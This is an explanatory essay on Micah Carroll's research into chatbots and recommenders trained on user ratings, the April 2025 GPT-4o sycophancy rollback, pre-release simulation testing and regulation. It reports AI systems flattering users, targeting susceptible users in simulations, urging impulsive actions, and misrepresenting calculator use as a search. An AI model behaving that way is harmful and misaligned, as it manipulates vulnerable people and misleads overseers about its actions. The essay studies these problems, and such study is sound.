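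A chatbot also has more room to manipulate because it writes new text. A recommender can only show a gambler what somebody has already posted, whereas a chatbot can write encouragement tailored to what the gambler has just told it. Feeds can also adapt, because people learn to post what the ranking rewards, but that takes time and the posts are usually public. Carroll thinks the harms of chatbots are harder for outsiders to see than those of social media.

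### How much harm recommenders have done

Large experiments have found that recommenders have small political effects or none, which makes the comparison less alarming. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site resembling YouTube and ran four experiments with almost 9,000 people. In three of them, some participants got balanced recommendations, while others got three out of four videos from the same political side as the one they had just watched. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. Sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and the team does not rule out long-term effects or harm to small vulnerable groups.

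*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer test, in which a browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. Five alternative rankings, most of them designed to reduce hostility between the parties, lowered an index of polarisation by an average of 0.03 standard deviations and had no effect on well-being. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had found no effect on polarisation. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly, but time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day, so a less divisive feed need not reduce engagement as much as the 2022 simulation suggests.

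These results count against the claim that feeds radicalise whole populations. They are weaker evidence about the small minorities that concern Carroll, because an effect on a few users barely changes the average. If a ranking moved 2% of users by half a standard deviation and did not affect anyone else, the average would move by only 0.01 standard deviations, a third of the effect that Stray and colleagues measured. For the same reason, these experiments cannot show that such a minority exists.

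### Steering a feed in plain language

Carroll has also worked on giving users more control. With CTRL-Rec, people tell a recommender what they want in ordinary words, such as no political content after 8pm. Carroll and colleagues, who include Marcus Williams, add one term to the usual score:

new score = old score + w × v(u, i, r)

Here v estimates how satisfied user u would be with item i, given request r. Asking a language model to judge every item would take far too long on a large platform, so the team had a language model make 220,000 judgments about films and trained a faster system to imitate them. This system turns requests and films into lists of numbers, which it combines to estimate v. It can process the films in advance, so each new request needs only one short computation.

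In a test with MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, a simulated user tried to make one person's recommendations resemble another's. Written requests closed about 30% to 45% of the gap that ordinary filters left. The team then asked 19 users of the film site Letterboxd to try the filters with and without written requests, for eight minutes each. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control at 5.4 with requests and 4.4 without, and their satisfaction at 5.7 and 4.9. They marked 16% of the films as interesting with requests and 14% without, which was not a statistically significant difference. The team concludes that the extra control did not reduce engagement. However, 19 film enthusiasts are too few to rule out a moderate loss, and picking a film is an easier case than a political feed.

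A written request avoids one weakness of ratings because the new term rewards matching what the person asked for, so the system gains nothing on that term by getting a reaction. The old engagement score remains in the sum, however. A standing request also puts a person's earlier wishes ahead of their later ones. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. CTRL-Rec lets Alice state either wish, but somebody still has to decide which one the system should follow.

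## The GPT-4o rollback and the lessons Carroll draws

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people too much. The update included a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Carroll had warned about this kind of training in his talk six months earlier.

### The release and the rollback

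Each ChatGPT update combines many small changes that OpenAI has tested separately. This one included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes how the company chose it. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept a handful that scored well for intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, which compare how different groups of users respond to different versions. Users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

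The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. Three employees told the newspaper that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gave a milder account on 2 May. It acknowledged that some testers felt the model was "slightly off", but said nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The company's release checks didn't include a sycophancy test, and it released the model because users in the trial liked it.

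The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged more serious faults, including "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". On Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

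OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In a hypothetical example, the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering answer 0.5 points ahead. If both signals have equal weight, the candid answer scores 0.5 points higher overall. If user ratings have three times the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.5 points higher, even though the scores from each signal are the same as before.

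OpenAI's two posts differ on how new the practice was. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a regular part of how it teaches its models, while the second calls the signal "additional". Both may be true. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, GPT-4o had already learned from users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Staff called this "local user preference optimization". So the April update seems to have given user feedback more influence on a model that had been learning from it for some time.

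### How closely the episode fits the warning

In the GPT-4o episode, as in Carroll's simulations, users gave better ratings to a model that was serving them worse, and routine tests did not reveal the problem. Carroll considers this a predictable result of training on ratings.

The episode is weaker evidence for Carroll's claim about hidden targeting, because GPT-4o flattered people in general. In the simulation where only 2% of users were gameable, the other users had nothing to complain about. If GPT-4o had flattered only a susceptible few, the public would probably not have noticed within a weekend.

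It is also unclear how much the ratings contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams attributed the problem to putting too much weight on conversations that users had liked. In its post, OpenAI more cautiously suggests that each of the combined changes may have played a part. Neither account includes the obvious check of training the same update without the new signal and comparing the two.

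OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory did so broadly. This hardly helps to settle whether the model targeted certain users, because using memory to single out a few users would also make its behaviour worse in some cases and barely change the average.

There is evidence that a minority of users came to serious harm. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. But ChatGPT may have given these people the same kind of validation it gave everyone else. An answer that irritates one person can reinforce another's delusion, so some users could have been harmed more than others even if ChatGPT didn't treat them differently. To test for targeting, OpenAI would need to compare the model's answers to similar messages from users with different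 histories.

OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures suggest how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT, but they don't measure how many it has harmed.

Whether the episode counts as manipulation depends on the definition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found no agreed definition but identified four elements that definitions tend to draw on. The last column of the table applies these elements to the April update.

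| Element | What it asks | The April update |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Does influencing people raise the system's score in training? | Yes, where flattery earned better ratings |
| Intent | Does the system behave as if it had planned the influence? | No public evidence |
| Covertness | Are people unaware of how the system is trying to change them? | Partly, since many users noticed the flattery |
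| Harm | Does the influence leave people worse off? | Probably for some, but the number is unknown |

Carroll and colleagues use "intent" to mean a pattern that looks like planning towards a goal, and they make no claim about machine minds. They think manipulation probably has to be covert, because influence that a person notices and accepts is persuasion. By that standard, GPT-4o's flattery was a borderline case of manipulation because it was so obvious, and subtler flattery could have been a clearer case.

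### Whether companies should use ratings at all

A month after the rollback, Carroll expressed surprise to The Washington Post that such training had already become "a common practice among major labs". The article gives evidence of this only for OpenAI. It also reports that Google and Meta were collecting more user data or making their chatbots friendlier, but neither amounts to training on ratings. Meta researchers had tested training on heart reactions, so there was public evidence about two large companies. Carroll may have known of others, but the public record did not show that the practice was common.

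Meta defended its products by saying that personalisation helps people do what they came to its apps to do, and that users have transparency and control. OpenAI cited its own research, which had found that emotional engagement with ChatGPT was rare, but this hardly addresses Carroll's concern about harm to a small group.

OpenAI defends ratings as often useful and does not promise in either of its posts to stop training on them. Emmett Shear, a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, warned that tuning models to please people can make them dangerous, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*. In a social media post, Shear argued that reward signals should not come from users at all. A model that games people's reactions learns to manipulate them, while gaming a maths test only yields answers that are technically correct. Ryan Lowe,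 who used to work at OpenAI, called any use of thumbs-up data risky.

Carroll's public position is less absolute. He accused companies of putting growth ahead of appropriate caution, but he did not call for a ban, and he thinks paid annotators have some of the same weaknesses as users. This seems the better position. Training on a thumbs-down for broken code is useful and carries little risk, but it is very risky to train on a thumbs-up from someone who has just asked whether to stop taking their medication. A company could use the first kind of feedback and discard the second, though it would need a reliable way to tell such conversations apart.

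Some critics would let companies use ratings to assess finished models but not to train them. The April episode shows a weakness in this compromise, because OpenAI also relied on user reactions when it chose HH and decided to release it. Choosing among a few candidates optimises for approval much less strongly than training on ratings does, but it still favours the candidate that pleases people most.

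Later reports suggest that OpenAI continued to rely heavily on user feedback. The Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-4o's popularity led engineers to keep using these signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. The newspaper also reported, according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, that chief executive Sam Altman called for "better use of user signals". The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads Altman once called dystopian* cites a report by The Information that engagement metrics were taking precedence in post-training. Much of this comes from unnamed insiders, and none of it shows how much weight OpenAI gave the signals.

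OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep using feedback and engagement signals. In August 2025 it introduced GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions, and some users complained that it was cold. That October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. He shared a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and says it tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful.

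In early 2026, when OpenAI was about to retire GPT-4o, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, or about 100,000 people by Fortune's (2026) estimate. Some felt that the newer model did not understand them as well. Their attachment is evidence of demand for GPT-4o, but it does not show whether the model was good for them.

### Why a fix may not last

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should reduce flattery that people soon tire of. But in 2023, when recommender platforms were considering a similar change, Carroll and colleagues warned that longer-term measures could reward slower manipulation that is harder to detect. A chatbot that makes someone dependent on it might score very well on satisfaction six months later.

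The team suggested asking people about their goals as well as their reactions. A platform could ask how much time someone wants to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. The second answer is less reliable because the platform has already influenced the person giving it. Companies may also dislike the answers to the first question, since some users will want to spend less time on the product.

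OpenAI also promised more personalisation. This could reduce sycophancy if people used it to ask for blunt answers, but it could also give the model more of the personal information that Carroll had warned it could exploit.

The rollback only partly fixed the problem. The restored version, from late March, was also too sycophantic by Altman's account, but going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. OpenAI replaced the version people were mocking with a milder one that still served hundreds of millions of users. This fits Carroll's warning that removing an obvious symptom can leave subtler ones behind, although OpenAI knew about the remaining sycophancy and accepted it.

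Carroll's simulations suggest that the incentive has to change. After his 2024 talk, an audience member asked whether a separate model could identify gameable users so that developers could exclude their ratings from training. Carroll thought this might be possible, because the chatbot sometimes stated in its written reasoning what made a user susceptible. The team had not tested the idea. It would also be risky, because the company would be building a tool to detect vulnerable people that could also help to exploit them.

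### Testing before release

OpenAI changed its review process after the rollback. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. The sycophancy tests were overdue, since its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Independent researchers later found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

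A general test may not be enough, since the model that harmed only a few users in Carroll's simulations passed the standard tests. Averages can also hide differences between topics. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people asked it for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to Anthropic figures that the software developer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026. A breakdown by type of user would address Carroll's concern more directly, but would be much harder to produce without intruding on people's privacy.

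Since joining OpenAI, Carroll has worked on a way to test models on realistic conversations, described in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next answer, and another model checks it for known kinds of misbehaviour. A separate automated audit looks for new kinds. After the release, the team compares its forecasts with how the model behaved.

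The fullest account is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, with Carroll as corresponding author. The study draws on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. When the frequency of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half, simulating deployment correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 comparisons. Tests made from prompts that had caused trouble before were right in only 7 of 13. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, but one misbehaviour, using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, was 21 times as common as predicted.

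This comes close to the remedy that Carroll's earlier work implies, because it tests a model on the kinds of conversations it will actually have. Such a test could find harm to small groups of users. Suppose one user in a thousand is gameable and the model gives those users a harmful answer 5% of the time. If everyone uses the chatbot equally, one answer in 20,000 is harmful, and a sample of 200,000 should contain about ten. The test would probably miss much rarer harms. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of including one.

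To detect sycophancy, a checker also has to recognise a harmful answer, which may be a bigger obstacle than sample size. The 19 categories that Sheahan and Carroll list in their companion post include mental health and emotional reliance, but not sycophancy. The method also replaces only one answer at a time, so it could miss a model that misleads someone over several weeks.

### Outside scrutiny and the law

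Carroll told The Washington Post that if a chatbot went wrong in this way, only the companies could detect "the harmful conversations happening with a small fraction of users". But in early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, ten days before the April update the company removed "mass manipulation" from the risks it assesses before a release. By November 2025, OpenAI had begun searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm.

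Carroll has made few formal policy proposals. In the 2023 paper, he and his co-authors recommended making audits easier, tackling the incentives to build manipulative systems and helping users understand how those systems work. They argued that companies and governments should not wait for certainty before taking precautions. They also cautioned that a company's own researchers may face conflicts of interest. That caution applies to the 2026 research, which OpenAI carried out and published itself.

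According to the paper, rules on manipulation are scattered across consumer, competition, contract and financial law. Many are hard to apply to a system that nobody designed to manipulate. Most American laws on deceptive trading do not require proof of intent, but courts still treat intent as important evidence. Another common test is how a reasonable person would respond, which makes little sense when a message is tailored to one individual. Companies may also be unable to recover what each person saw.

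The European Union's AI Act deals with part of this problem. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities arising from age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans cover a system's effects as well as its maker's objectives, so a company could not avoid them just by showing that it never meant to manipulate anyone. A regulator would still need evidence of what the chatbot said to the people it harmed.

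Sheahan and Carroll's 2026 post offers outsiders a partial substitute for that evidence. They applied the same method to WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. On average, their estimates were within about a factor of three of the rates OpenAI measured in private data. They urge AI companies to check public collections against their private records and to help build newer ones. This would help outside researchers measure common failures, but it would help less with the users Carroll worries about most. People in a crisis may be the least likely to share their conversations, and the WildChat transcripts do not include the personal memories that chatbots can now use.
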